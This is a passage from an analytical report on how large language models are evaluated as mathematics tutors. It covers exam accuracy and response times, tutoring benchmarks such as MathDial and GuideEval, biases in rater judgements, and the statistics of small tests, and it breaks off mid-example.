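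Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts*, found that Google's Gemini models replied much faster than other models that wrote about as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 38 tokens for every token of the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 wrote fewer, 31, but was the slowest model in the comparison, at 128 seconds. Jiang and colleagues warn that network and server conditions may have affected these times.

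### The Korean university entrance exam

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of response time on a school exam. It used the mathematics section of South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test, which about half a million people take each year. The researchers typed up all 46 questions within two hours of the exam's release on 13 November 2025 and tested only models released before that date, so the questions could not have been in the models' training data.

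A pupil has 100 minutes to answer 30 questions, of which 22 are common to all pupils and 8 are from an elective in probability and statistics, calculus or geometry. The 24 models had to answer the questions for all three electives. They received the questions as text, as images, or as text with the figures attached, although ten took only text. The questions were in Korean, and the instructions were in Korean or English. The table shows some results for text with Korean instructions.

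| Model | Questions right | Time for all 46 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Codex | 100% | 72 min | $1.80 |
| Grok 4 | 97.8% | 112 min | $11.48 |
| GPT-5 | 95.7% | 42 min | $1.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 95.7% | 22 min | $0.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.7% | 181 min | $0.87 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 82.6% | 565 min | $2.09 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 80.4% | 5 min | $0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.7% | 9 min | $0.04 |

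(Pyeon and colleagues describe the scores as exam marks scaled to 100, but the values fit only the share of questions right: 95.7% is 44 out of 46. They also label the times as average milliseconds, though the numbers are total seconds.)

Each question is worth 2.2 percentage points, so the models near the top are hard to tell apart by accuracy. Response times differ far more. DeepSeek R1 took eight times as long as gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, to answer the same number of questions correctly.

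Pyeon and colleagues found no significant correlation between response time and score across the 24 models, but extra reasoning time may still help. The models differ in ability, hardware and style, and these differences can hide a benefit each model gets from reasoning for longer. With only 24 models, the test could also have missed a moderate correlation.

To see how much a time limit would matter, the researchers extended the pupils' 100 minutes to 152, in proportion to the extra marks available. Four models overran. Kimi K2 Thinking's score fell from 82.6% to 12.5% when its late answers were discarded. The exact drop is doubtful, because 12.5% of 46 questions isn't a whole number, though it does equal 19 of the 152 exam marks. The limit is also rather artificial, because the script sent each model one question at a time. With 46 separate chats running at once, a model could finish in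 about the time of its slowest answer. For a pupil with one question, Kimi's average of 12 minutes per question is more useful.

The input format changed both scores and times. With Korean instructions, Grok 4 fell from 97.8% on text to 52.2% on images and took two and a half times as long. GPT-5 Codex got every question right in all three formats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on images than on text. Only eight questions had figures, and those could be solved from the wording alone. A pupil who photographs a page may therefore get a slower and worse answer than tests with typed questions suggest. English instructions helped many models, including MiniMax M2, which rose from 82.6% to 97.8% on text.

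Difficulty for pupils was a better guide to the models' accuracy here than on the Kazakh exam. On average, the models scored between 93% and 97% on questions worth two or three marks, but 71% on those worth four. Calculus was their weakest area. Official statistics on pupils' results had not yet been published, so the study couldn't compare models and pupils question by question.

Pyeon and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at four reasoning settings, each with three settings for the length of the visible explanation. Its score rose from 82.6 (38 of 46 questions) at minimal reasoning to 100 (all 46) at high reasoning, which used four to five times as many tokens. The length of the explanation barely affected the score. They conclude that minimal or default reasoning is often the most practical choice.

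Minimal reasoning seems a poor choice for a homework tool, because GPT-5 got eight of 46 questions wrong with it, and a pupil would probably wait longer to avoid those errors. Medium is easier to justify, since high reasoning beat the typical medium setting by only 2 to 3 points, or about one question. A one-question difference on one exam is too little evidence to settle whether high is worth the wait. The runs were also not repeated at other hours, so token counts are a safer guide than minutes to how much computation the reasoning takes.

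### When several calls are worth the cost

Some tools call a model several times for each question and combine the results. In August 2026, Leins and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with five open models, giving each model 200 problems from the AMC, an American high-school contest. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models. Output tokens count four times as much as input tokens because companies charge more for them.

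| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one plain call |
|---|---|---|
| One call, plain prompt | 89.3% | 1 |
| One call, told to work step by step | 87.9% | 1.2 |
| The model criticises and revises its answer | 89.8% | 2.1 |
| The model picks the best of three answers | 90.5% | 3.8 |
| Two copies debate and a third judges | 89.1% | 3.6 |

The best method scored 1.2 percentage points higher than a plain call, or 12 more correct answers on 1,000 problems. Each additional correct answer takes about as much response time as 230 ordinary replies. Leins and colleagues report gains of up to 2.6 points because they compare the methods with the step-by-step prompt, which did slightly worse than the plain one.

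The averages also hide large differences between models. Debate raised Gemma 4's score by 11 points over the step-by-step prompt, but that prompt had lowered its score by 9 points. Debate lowered GLM 4.7 Flash's score by 9.5 points. Extra calls did not help more on harder problems, so a tool can't just reserve them for difficult questions. On programming tasks, where a single call succeeded only 62% of the time, revising the answer raised the success rate by 4.5 points, so extra calls may help more when a model has more room to improve.

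Leins and colleagues counted tokens instead of seconds because response times depend on the provider. Token counts don't translate directly into waiting time, however. A tool can request three answers at once, so the pupil waits for the slowest and then for the choice between them. Revision has to happen in sequence, so if an answer, a critique and a new version take 20 seconds each, the pupil waits a minute. For school problems that a good model already solves in one call, neither method seems worth it.

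### What speed means for a pupil

How much a delay matters depends on how the model is used. Suppose a pupil working on x² − 6x + k = 0 writes 36 + 4k = 0 and asks whether that is right. The pupil needs only a few words about the sign. If the model reasons for a minute before each reply, ten exchanges add ten minutes of waiting, and the pupil may well have stopped thinking about the equation by then. A one-minute delay is harmless when a teacher is preparing a worksheet, when a tool marks homework overnight, or when the pupil has another exercise to work on.

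Experiments on delay give mixed results. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people found slower agents less engaging and less competent, and were less willing to talk to them again. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan and Yin (2026) had people use a model for writing and advice, with a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first token. The wait barely changed how people used the model, but those who waited 2 seconds rated its output as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. Many assumed that a pause meant the model was deliberating. Neither study involved pupils learning mathematics, but the second shows that users can rate answers more highly because of a delay that doesn't improve them.

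Limited evidence from tutoring favours quick replies. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) studied one-hour tutoring sessions for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate study. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies went with more messages from the student, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains on a later test. These are correlations, and the faster tutors may have differed in other ways, such as the length of their explanations. Most participants were aged 18 to 23.

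*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with Khanmigo, the AI tutor from Khan Academy, a non-profit that runs free online lessons. Khan Academy shortened the output of a hidden step that checks the pupil's mathematics before the tutor replies. The median time to a full response fell by 33%, and pupils' conversations grew by about 5%. The paper doesn't list a significant change in its main measure of success, whether pupils got the next question right on their own.

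A longer conversation isn't necessarily a better one. In another Khanmigo experiment, the team reduced the guidance that the checking step passed to the tutor. Replies began 8% sooner and conversations grew by 8%, but cognitive engagement, a measure of whether pupils work on the problem rather than just ask for the answer, fell by 18%. The tutor also became much less likely to give the answer away, and Udeshi and colleagues think more pupils kept asking for it. If so, some of the extra messages came from pupils trying to avoid the work.

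A model's response time also doesn't measure how long a pupil thinks. A pupil may do five minutes of algebra after a hint that arrived in 2 seconds, and none after a full solution. A study of pupils' effort has to record the time between the reply and the pupil's next step, and look at what the pupil wrote, since the pupil may simply have taken a break during a long gap. Even then, less time isn't necessarily better, because pupils can finish an exercise faster and learn less from it.

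## Scoring guidance given to a pupil

A tutor has to help the pupil find the answer instead of simply giving it. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the model Qwen2.5, one general and one specialised in mathematics. They did about equally well on the last and hardest questions in chains of school problems (82.2% and 83.2%), but as tutors the general version scored 58.3 out of 100 and the mathematical one 30.8.

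Tutoring consists of diagnosing the error, choosing how much to reveal, responding to what the pupil says next, and checking that the pupil has understood.

### Four replies to one mistake

Suppose a pupil working on the equal-roots problem, x² − 6x + k = 0, correctly writes 36 − 4k = 0 but concludes that k = −9 instead of 9. A tutor could reply in any of these ways.

| Reply | What it does for the pupil |
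|---|---|
| "36 = 4k, so k is 9." | Gives the answer. The pupil can copy it without finding the slip. |
| "Well done, you used the discriminant and found k." | Praises the error. The pupil leaves with −9. |
| "Your equation is right. What is 36 − 4k when k is −9?" | Asks a useful question. The pupil should get 72 instead of 0. |
| "What is the next step?" | Asks an empty question. The pupil thinks the problem is finished and learns nothing new. |

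The praise is half true, since the pupil did use the discriminant correctly, so it is easy to miss that the reply is bad. The useful question shows the pupil which part to keep and includes a check that works on any equation. The last two replies would get the same mark if the score only counted questions.

### Diagnosing the error

The tutor has to notice that −9 is wrong and that the mistake comes after the equation 36 − 4k = 0. The cause is harder to find because the pupil left out the line of working that would show it. The pupil may have turned the equation into −4k = 36, or found 9 and added a stray minus sign.

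In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models find errors better on problems they can solve, using 400 problems from GSM8K and 400 from MATH. GPT-4 and GPT-5 first solved each problem. In a separate task, each model read a worked solution and had to give the number of the first wrong step or report that there was none. The table shows percentages.

| | GPT-4, GSM8K | GPT-5, GSM8K | GPT-4, MATH | GPT-5, MATH |
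|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 94.9 | 97.4 | 29.8 | 30.5 |
| Correct verdicts, problems the model solved | 48.6 | 50.2 | 61.5 | 70.5 |
| Correct verdicts, problems it failed | 6.6 | 16.1 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| Correct verdicts, solutions with an error | 4.7 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| Correct verdicts, solutions without one | 91.2 | 97.1 | 72.9 | 87.4 |

Verdicts were 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate on the problems a model had solved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that skill at solving supports skill at assessing, but the study doesn't show that models find errors better on problems they can solve. The last two rows suggest another explanation. Nearly all the correct verdicts were "no error", about 95% of them for GPT-5 on GSM8K. A marker that always gave this verdict would also be more accurate on the problems it could solve if those problems more often came with a correct solution.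 This was the case on MATH, where the percentages imply that at least 55% of the problems GPT-5 solved came with a correct solution, compared with 39% of all the problems.

The very low scores on flawed solutions may also be partly because the models numbered steps differently from the answer key. Shi and colleagues set a similar task and combined accuracy on flawed and sound solutions into one score out of 100. GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, scored 78.3 on their task, while GPT-5's comparable score in Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K test was 9.2.

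Models also do much better when they don't have to identify which step is wrong. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on mathematics chats from Khan Academy. The models noticed 66% to 81% of the wrong answers and accepted 86% to 93% of the right ones. Even the best model missed about one wrong answer in five, and a pupil who gets no correction will probably take that as approval.

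### Choosing how much to reveal

A tutor who never reveals anything can leave a pupil stuck. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *MathDial*, recorded how teachers handle this. They had 91 people with teaching experience tutor a simulated pupil, a language model prompted to make a particular mistake on a grade-school word problem. Before writing each message, the teacher had to choose one of four moves:

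- focus: direct the pupil to something that helps solve this problem
- probing: ask the pupil to explain a step, or change the problem to explore the idea behind it
- telling: reveal a strategy or the answer
- generic: greet the pupil or keep the conversation going

Teachers told pupils more as conversations went on, often because the pupil was stuck on one step. The teachers reported clearing up the confusion in 89% of conversations. They did this mainly through questions in about 75% of all conversations, and by revealing most of the answer in 14%.

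Macina and colleagues then let models tutor the simulated pupil and defined two measures:

Success@k = conversations in which the pupil reaches the right answer within k turns ÷ all conversations

Telling@k = conversations in which the tutor states the final answer within k turns, before the pupil has reached it ÷ all conversations

| Tutor | Success@5 | Telling@5 | Success@10 | Telling@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
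| Always asks "What is the next step?" | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 29% | 16% | 53% | 32% |
| Small model trained on the teachers' conversations | 30% | under 1% | 39% | 4% |
| Human teachers | 59% | under 1% | 82% | 4% |

The first row shows a baseline that repeats an empty question until the conversation ends. It never reveals anything, so its telling score is perfect, and the simulated pupil still reaches the answer 25% of the time. Any tutor's success rate should therefore be compared with 25% rather than with zero. After five turns, ChatGPT's success rate was only 4 percentage points above this baseline.

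Telling and success also overlap, because a pupil who repeats an answer the tutor has just given counts as a success. After ten turns with ChatGPT, 53% of the pupils had succeeded and 32% had been told the answer, so at least 21% succeeded without being told. For the trained model, the share was at least 35%. A study can remove this uncertainty by reporting the exact share.

Telling@k counts only cases where the tutor gives the final answer. If a tutor writes "add 4k to both sides, then divide by 4", the pupil only has to work out 36 ÷ 4, but this doesn't count as telling.

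The ChatGPT scores are now out of date, and scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Chudziak and Kostka (2025), in *AI-Powered Math Tutoring*, ran the same test with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. With a prompt that asked for guiding questions and gradual support, both models scored higher on success and lower on telling than with MathDial's basic prompt. A bare model's result may therefore be a poor guide to how a tutoring product built on it performs, so the test should use the product's own prompt.

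### What a simulated pupil can hide

Simulated pupils are cheap, and they let a researcher present every tutor with the same mistake. Most of the teachers in the MathDial study found the simulated pupils' behaviour plausible for a sixth grader, but plausibility is a weak test of a simulated pupil. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies of model tutors, lists several ways a simulated pupil can make a tutor look better than it is. The pupil's confusion may be fake, or it may learn at an unrealistic speed. If similar models play the pupil and mark the tutor, both may favour the same habits.

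On the equal-roots problem, the simulated pupil would probably be a model that can solve the equation but has been told to write −9. A vague "are you sure?" might prompt it to write 9, while a real pupil would stay stuck. Researchers can check for this by giving real and simulated pupils the same hints and comparing how often each group corrects the mistake.

These faults matter more when developers train a tutor on the simulated pupil's success. Adak and colleagues describe such an experiment, in which pushing for immediate success made the tutor reveal more solutions.

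### Responding to what the pupil says next

Even the useful question can leave a pupil with the wrong answer. A pupil who has trouble with signs may work out 36 − 4 × (−9) as 36 − 36, get 0, and conclude that −9 is right. Repeating the question won't help, so the tutor has to turn to the product of two negative numbers.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?*, built a benchmark called GuideEval to test whether models adapt in this way. They took 800 real conversations from a tutoring platform for middle-school science and created pairs in which only the pupil's last message differs. In some pairs the pupil gives a right or a wrong answer, and in others the pupil reports understanding or confusion. The benchmark has 5,177 cases. GPT-4o-mini marked the replies of 15 models, using this rubric:

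- perception: 1 for stating whether the pupil is right, 0.5 for only implying it, 0 for getting it wrong
- adaptation: 1 for moving on when the pupil is ready or explaining differently when the pupil is not, otherwise 0
- questioning: 0 for no question, 1 for a question about facts, 2 for one about a procedure or calculation, 3 for one that calls for reasoning or transfer

The table shows average marks for five models on the pairs with right and wrong answers.

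| Model | Perception, right answer | Perception, wrong answer | Adaptation, wrong answer | Question depth, right answer | Question depth, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 2.14 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 2.23 | 2.09 |
| SocraticLM | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.33 | 1.35 |

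All five models were better at confirming right answers than at correcting wrong ones. SocraticLM, which its developers had trained to teach through questions, did worst by far after a wrong answer.

The perception marks for wrong answers may make the models look weaker than they are. The useful question about k = −9 only implies that the answer is wrong, so it would probably earn 0.5. A tutor who always hinted like this would average 0.5, the same as one who corrected half the errors and praised the other half. But Liu and colleagues found that many of the middling marks came from vague comments and changes of subject, so the weakness is partly real. A study that uses this rubric should report how often each mark occurred, and above all how often a model accepted a wrong answer.

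Most models adapted better when pupils said they were confused than when a wrong answer was the only sign of trouble. Qwen3-32B responded well to both versions in 84% of the pairs that contrasted understanding with confusion, but in 76% of those that contrasted a right answer with a wrong one.

GPT-4o-mini agreed with human markers on 89% to 97% of the replies they both marked, depending on the criterion. But the conversations were about science, and all the models in the table have successors, so the rubric is more useful to a mathematics study than the ranking.

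### Checking understanding

If the pupil now writes k = 9, the tutor still can't tell whether the pupil understood the slip or simply dropped the minus sign. It would help to ask for k in x² − 10x + k = 0, or to ask why the discriminant has to be zero.

MathDial's list of moves includes changing the problem in this way, as a form of probing. But Success@k is settled as soon as the pupil gives the right answer, so a tutor gains nothing by checking further. GuideEval does reward such checks, since a question about what happens when a condition changes earns its top mark. The same question would also earn the top mark if the tutor put it to a pupil who was still lost. Liu and colleagues therefore also look at whether questions get easier when the pupil is in trouble. GPT-4.1's questions hardly did, with an average depth of 2.25 after right answers and 2.13 after wrong ones. (GuideEval's published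 table seems to swap the columns for this difference, so it is safer to calculate it from the averages.)

Checking a pupil's understanding also requires a sound problem. Shi and colleagues asked models to write practice problems similar to a given one, with solutions, and used a model to judge their validity, correctness and similarity. GPT-4o met 72% of the criteria and the general version of Qwen2.5 met 78%. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5 met 83%, although it was a weaker tutor in conversation than the general version.

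Solving a second equation a minute later is only weak evidence of learning. Finding out whether the pupil can do it next week without help requires trials with real pupils.

### Rubrics for a single reply

Many studies stop a conversation at the pupil's mistake, collect one reply from each tutor and mark it. This takes less work than following whole conversations, and every tutor faces the same situation.

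KMP-Bench, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues, scores the guidance a model gives pupils in mathematics from kindergarten to eighth grade, so it stops below high-school level. The model writes the tutor's next message in one of about 4,600 artificial conversations, and a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compares it with a reference reply. The criteria include four general criteria and three for each of six teaching principles: challenge, explanation, modelling, practice, questioning and feedback. The main score is an average win rate against the reference replies. DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.5 and GPT-4o 48.2.

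The prompt names the one or two principles the reply should follow. KMP-Bench therefore tests whether a model can ask a good question when told to, but not whether it would ask one without being told. For the pupil with k = −9, deciding whether to ask is much of the tutor's job. Gemini 2.0 Flash also wrote most of the material behind the conversations, which could favour tutors that write like it. However, human markers agreed with about 90% of its judgements in a sample, and its own replies scored only 41.1, so any bias can't be very strong.

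*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared seven models with human tutors on 296 elementary and middle-school conversations, each stopped at a pupil's error. Expert tutors and all seven models replied to every conversation, and novice tutors replied to 76. Human annotators had scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of four qualities: identifying the mistake, locating it, giving guidance, and making clear what the pupil should do next.

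Experts scored above the average for all replies to the same error, while novices scored well below it. The larger models scored close to the experts, but Phi-3, one of the smallest, was at about the novices' level. The experts' biggest advantage was in telling the pupil what to do next, one of GPT-4's weaker points.

A reply loses no marks on any of the four qualities for giving the answer away. A reply that points out the slip in solving 36 − 4k = 0, explains it and states that k = 9 could earn full marks for the first three, or 6 out of 8. The useful question might score no higher, because it only implies that there is a mistake. Replies described as "approaching expert quality" on this scale may therefore tell pupils a great deal, so a study that uses the scale should add a separate mark for how much the reply reveals.

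### Blind comparisons by teachers

Teachers can also read two conversations without knowing who or what wrote them, and choose the better one. This lets them consider things that a rubric leaves out, but it is harder to tell why they chose as they did.

*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 210 MathDial conversations with one in which a GPT-4 tutor handled the same mistake. The tutor ran inside a program that guarded against incorrect feedback. Thirty-five raters who reported teaching experience read the first five turns of each conversation, with five raters per pair.

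The model led narrowly on all four criteria. Its average lead was 0.65 votes out of five for empathy, 0.55 for scaffolding (helping pupils to reach the answer themselves), 0.55 for conciseness and 0.25 for engagement. The engagement lead could easily be due to chance. Agreement between raters was low, with kappas from 0.11 to 0.25.

The human tutors also had some disadvantages. They typed without a spelling checker and may have tried less hard because the pupil was a model. Raters didn't see the pupil's original working, which the GPT-4 tutor ignored in more than half of the pairs, starting from scratch instead. In those pairs, raters found the human tutor more engaging.

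Google's LearnLM Team ran a larger comparison in May 2025, which included Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 1,333 match-ups, educators played a pupil and talked to two models in turn about mathematics and many other subjects. A pool of 206 educators and other experts then read the conversations and chose the better tutor. Leaving out ties, they preferred Gemini in 73.2% of its match-ups. Its lead was smallest, at 61%, against ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then in the ChatGPT app.

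The educators who had played the pupils, however, rated Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally when asked which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal. One thought ChatGPT-4o a poor tutor but wrote that "as a lazy student, I'd have loved it". A school may therefore choose a different tool if it asks only its pupils, rather than its teachers, which they prefer.

Google wrote the rubric and scenarios, and it had already trained Gemini for teaching. Blinding kept the raters from favouring a brand, but it can't correct for a test built around qualities a developer has worked on. The interface also didn't display mathematical notation written in LaTeX, a common typesetting code, so answers that used it heavily would have been hard to read. The result is decent evidence that teachers liked Gemini's tutoring style in these scenarios, but weaker evidence about which model is best for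 algebra.

To rank the models, the LearnLM Team used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tutor i a strength sᵢ and assumes that it beats tutor j with probability

sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Doubling every tutor's strength leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the ranking shows only which tutor raters preferred within the group. One tutor would still rank first even if all of them gave away answers.

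### "Pedagogy" scored without a pupil

Some studies score teaching from a worked solution alone. Adhitya, Bustaren and Luzano (2026), in *Comparing Accuracy, Language, and Pedagogy in AI-Generated Exponential Equation Solutions*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and MathGPT to solve three equations:

- 3²ˣ⁻¹ = 1/27
- 4 to the power x² − x − 4 equals 1/2 to the power 2 − 2x
- 2²ˣ⁺¹ − 9 · 2ˣ + 4 = 0

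The study analysed only the first reply from each chatbot. Under "pedagogy", it considered whether the reply included scaffolding steps, how it communicated, and whether it confirmed its answer. All four chatbots found the right values. The study describes MathGPT as oriented towards rigour, ChatGPT towards efficiency, DeepSeek towards reflection and Gemini towards accessibility. DeepSeek was given its label because it substituted its answers back into the equations.

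That is a good habit for a pupil to see, and the descriptions may help a teacher who wants a worked example to hand out. But the prompt asked each chatbot to solve for x, so a full solution was the proper response. The chatbots had no pupil's work to look at, so they had no error to diagnose and no reason to withhold part of the solution. DeepSeek checked its own answer, but the study could not observe whether any of the chatbots would check a pupil's understanding or how they would react to a confused reply.

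Three chatbots also lost marks in the study for joining two solutions with "and" instead of "or". Whether "and" is wrong depends on the whole sentence. "x = 3 and x = −1" is impossible as a single condition, but "the solutions are 3 and −1" is correct.

A researcher could use the same equations to test guidance. For the third equation, the researcher could add a pupil who sets y = 2ˣ and writes y² − 9y + 4 = 0. The first term should be 2y², because 2²ˣ⁺¹ is 2 · (2ˣ)². The chatbot would have to find the missing 2 and help the pupil see where it comes from. Its reply to a second message from the pupil would show whether it can adapt.

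### Do raters reward teaching or style?

Most of these scores depend on someone's idea of a good reply, and raters may mistake polish for good teaching. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about this. Over the full conversations, the GPT-4 tutor took more turns than the human in 135 pairs and fewer in 68, yet raters judged it more concise. They picked GPT-4 as more concise 74% of the time when its conversation was shorter, but picked the human only 40% of the time when the human's was shorter. Raters saw only the opening turns, so human tutors who started slowly and sped up later may explain part of this. But one rater's votes on different criteria also agreed more closely than different raters' votes on the same criterion, which suggests that a general impression influenced the votes on all four criteria.

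Abdulsalam and Aroyehun's data only partly support this worry. They estimated how the marks changed with each feature of a reply, holding the others constant. A varied vocabulary had one of the strongest positive links with the marks (0.65 for each standard deviation), and it is hard to see why that alone would help a pupil with k = −9. But longer replies did not get significantly higher marks, and more polite ones got slightly lower marks (−0.16). Replies that pressed the pupil to reconsider the answer got higher marks (0.59), as they should if the marks reflect good teaching, although the program that detected such replies was not very reliable.

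A questioning style doesn't guarantee high marks either. SocraticLM scored only 18.5 on KMP-Bench, as well as doing badly on GuideEval.

The criteria for expert ratings come from research on teaching, and experts outscored novices, which would be hard to explain if raters cared only about polish. This is a fair defence of the ratings, but most of the research concerns human teachers. The LearnLM Team suggests that guiding questions work partly because pupils trust and respect their teacher, and that pupils may be less willing to do the work when the questions come from a model. A reply can follow good practice and still lead the pupil to ask for the answer.

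Ratings also remain far more common than evidence of learning. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 76 had evidence on at least the quality of teaching, but only 10 measured what people learned.

Expert ratings are a sound way to reject a tutor that praises k = −9 or gives away the answer at once, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two tutors that both ask sensible questions. A study can test its raters by including a few prepared replies, such as a warm, fluent message that accepts −9 and a blunt one with a typing error that asks the pupil to check −9 by substituting it back. If raters prefer the warm message, they are mostly scoring style.

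## Combining the scores and comparing models

When a study scores answers, steps, response time and guidance, different models usually lead on different scores. To name a winner, researchers often rank the models by a composite score, which is a weighted sum of the individual scores. The ranking depends partly on the weights and partly on chance, because every test has a limited number of problems.

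### Eleven models on a Bulgarian exam

Stamenkova (2025), in *Large Language Models*, a study from Sofia University, gave eleven open models eight problems from Bulgaria's national exam for grade 10. The exam offers four options per question, but Stamenkova removed them, so the models had to give short answers that matched the key exactly. The solutions also earned marks on a rubric:

- structure (0 to 2): clear steps that lead to the answer
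- curriculum fit (0 to 2): methods from the official Bulgarian curriculum
- critical errors (0 to −2): −1 for a minor miscalculation, −2 for a wrong concept
- language (0 to 2): correct Bulgarian with the right mathematical terms

The table shows the average marks. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

| Model | Solved | Structure | Curriculum fit | Critical errors | Language | Quality |
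|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (123B) | 7 of 8 | 1.88 | 1.88 | −0.25 | 1.63 | 85.4% |
| Mistral (22B) | 8 of 8 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.38 | 81.3% |
| BgGPT (9B) | 7 of 8 | 1.75 | 1.50 | −0.25 | 1.88 | 81.3% |
| BgGPT (27B) | 7 of 8 | 1.75 | 1.50 | −0.38 | 1.88 | 79.2% |
| Mathstral (7B) | 7 of 8 | 1.88 | 1.63 | 0 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| LLaMA 3.3 (70B) | 7 of 8 | 1.38 | 1.00 | −0.13 | 1.13 | 56.3% |
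| Mixtral (8×22B) | 4 of 8 | 1.43 | 1.29 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 (7B) | 8 of 8 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 54.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 4 of 8 | 1.13 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 1.63 | 41.7% |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.88 | −0.75 | 0.88 | 33.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 1 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −1.13 | 0.75 | 12.5% |

The quality score is the sum of the four marks divided by 6, the highest possible sum. Mixtral 8×22B's score matches this formula only if two of its averages cover seven solutions and the missing marks count as zero. The score doesn't directly include the share of problems solved.

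DeepSeek R1 and Mistral (22B) both solved all eight problems, but DeepSeek scored 54% for quality and Mistral scored 81%. Based on the marks in the table, language accounts for about 19 of the 27 points between them. DeepSeek often mixed Bulgarian with Russian or English. Stamenkova attributes DeepSeek's lower score to frequent small departures from the Bulgarian curriculum, but curriculum fit accounts for only about 4 points of the difference.

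The study also describes BgGPT, a model family adapted to Bulgarian, as more closely aligned with the curriculum. BgGPT scored highest on language, but its curriculum score of 1.50 equals DeepSeek's and is lower than Mathstral's.

### Correct solutions by unfamiliar methods

The curriculum-fit finding is still useful, because a pupil may be unable to follow a correct solution. One of Stamenkova's examples asks for the product of the roots of x² − 6x + 4 = 0. Bulgarian pupils use Viète's formulas, which give the product directly as the constant term, 4. Some models first found the roots, 3 + √5 and 3 − √5, and then multiplied them.

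Inequalities such as (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) > 0 caused a similar mismatch. The curriculum prescribes the interval method, in which pupils mark 1, 2 and 3 on a number line and find the sign of the product in each interval. Some models instead worked through the possible signs of the factors case by case.

These methods are slower, but a pupil could probably follow them. Calculus is a bigger problem. Stamenkova also tried DeepSeek's chatbot by hand, and it used calculus to find the maximum of a quadratic function. For −x² + 6x − 4, that means setting the derivative, −2x + 6, equal to zero. When told to keep to the curriculum, the chatbot completed the square, which here gives 5 − (x − 3)² and a maximum of 5. It used the standard formula for the vertex only when Stamenkova asked for it.

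A tenth-grader who needs help is unlikely to know which method to request, but the maker of a tutoring tool could list the permitted methods in the tool's hidden prompt. Poor curriculum fit is therefore probably easier to correct than poor algebra. A study should test the model with this list in its prompt, since the model may not follow it.

### What eight problems can show

The success rates are estimates from only eight problems. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the success rate on problems of the same kind, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a success rate p on n problems, the Wilson interval is

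[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For eight problems it gives these ranges.

| Solved | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 53% to 98% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 22% to 78% |
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 2% to 47% |

A model that solved everything may therefore fail on nearly a third of similar problems.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small tests. For 8 out of 8 it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail, and for 7 out of 8 it runs from 65% to 110%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such intervals on simulated tests with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.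 The Bayesian interval for 8 out of 8 runs from 66% to 99.7%.

Such an interval does not cover the other sources of error. Stamenkova chose the eight problems rather than drawing them at random, and the exam had been public for about nine months when the models were tested in March 2025.

The rubric scores are uncertain too. Each model's eight solutions could earn up to six marks each, for a maximum of 48. The top four models earned 41, 39, 39 and 38, so marking a few solutions more strictly could reorder them. Stamenkova reports no check by a second marker.

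### Comparing models that sat the same problems

Because both models answered the same problems, a paired test can show a difference between them even when their intervals overlap. It compares the models problem by problem, which removes much of the variation that comes from some problems being harder for both. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* also recommends analysing paired differences.

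McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers. Suppose model A solves 90 of 100 problems and model B solves 82, with these results.

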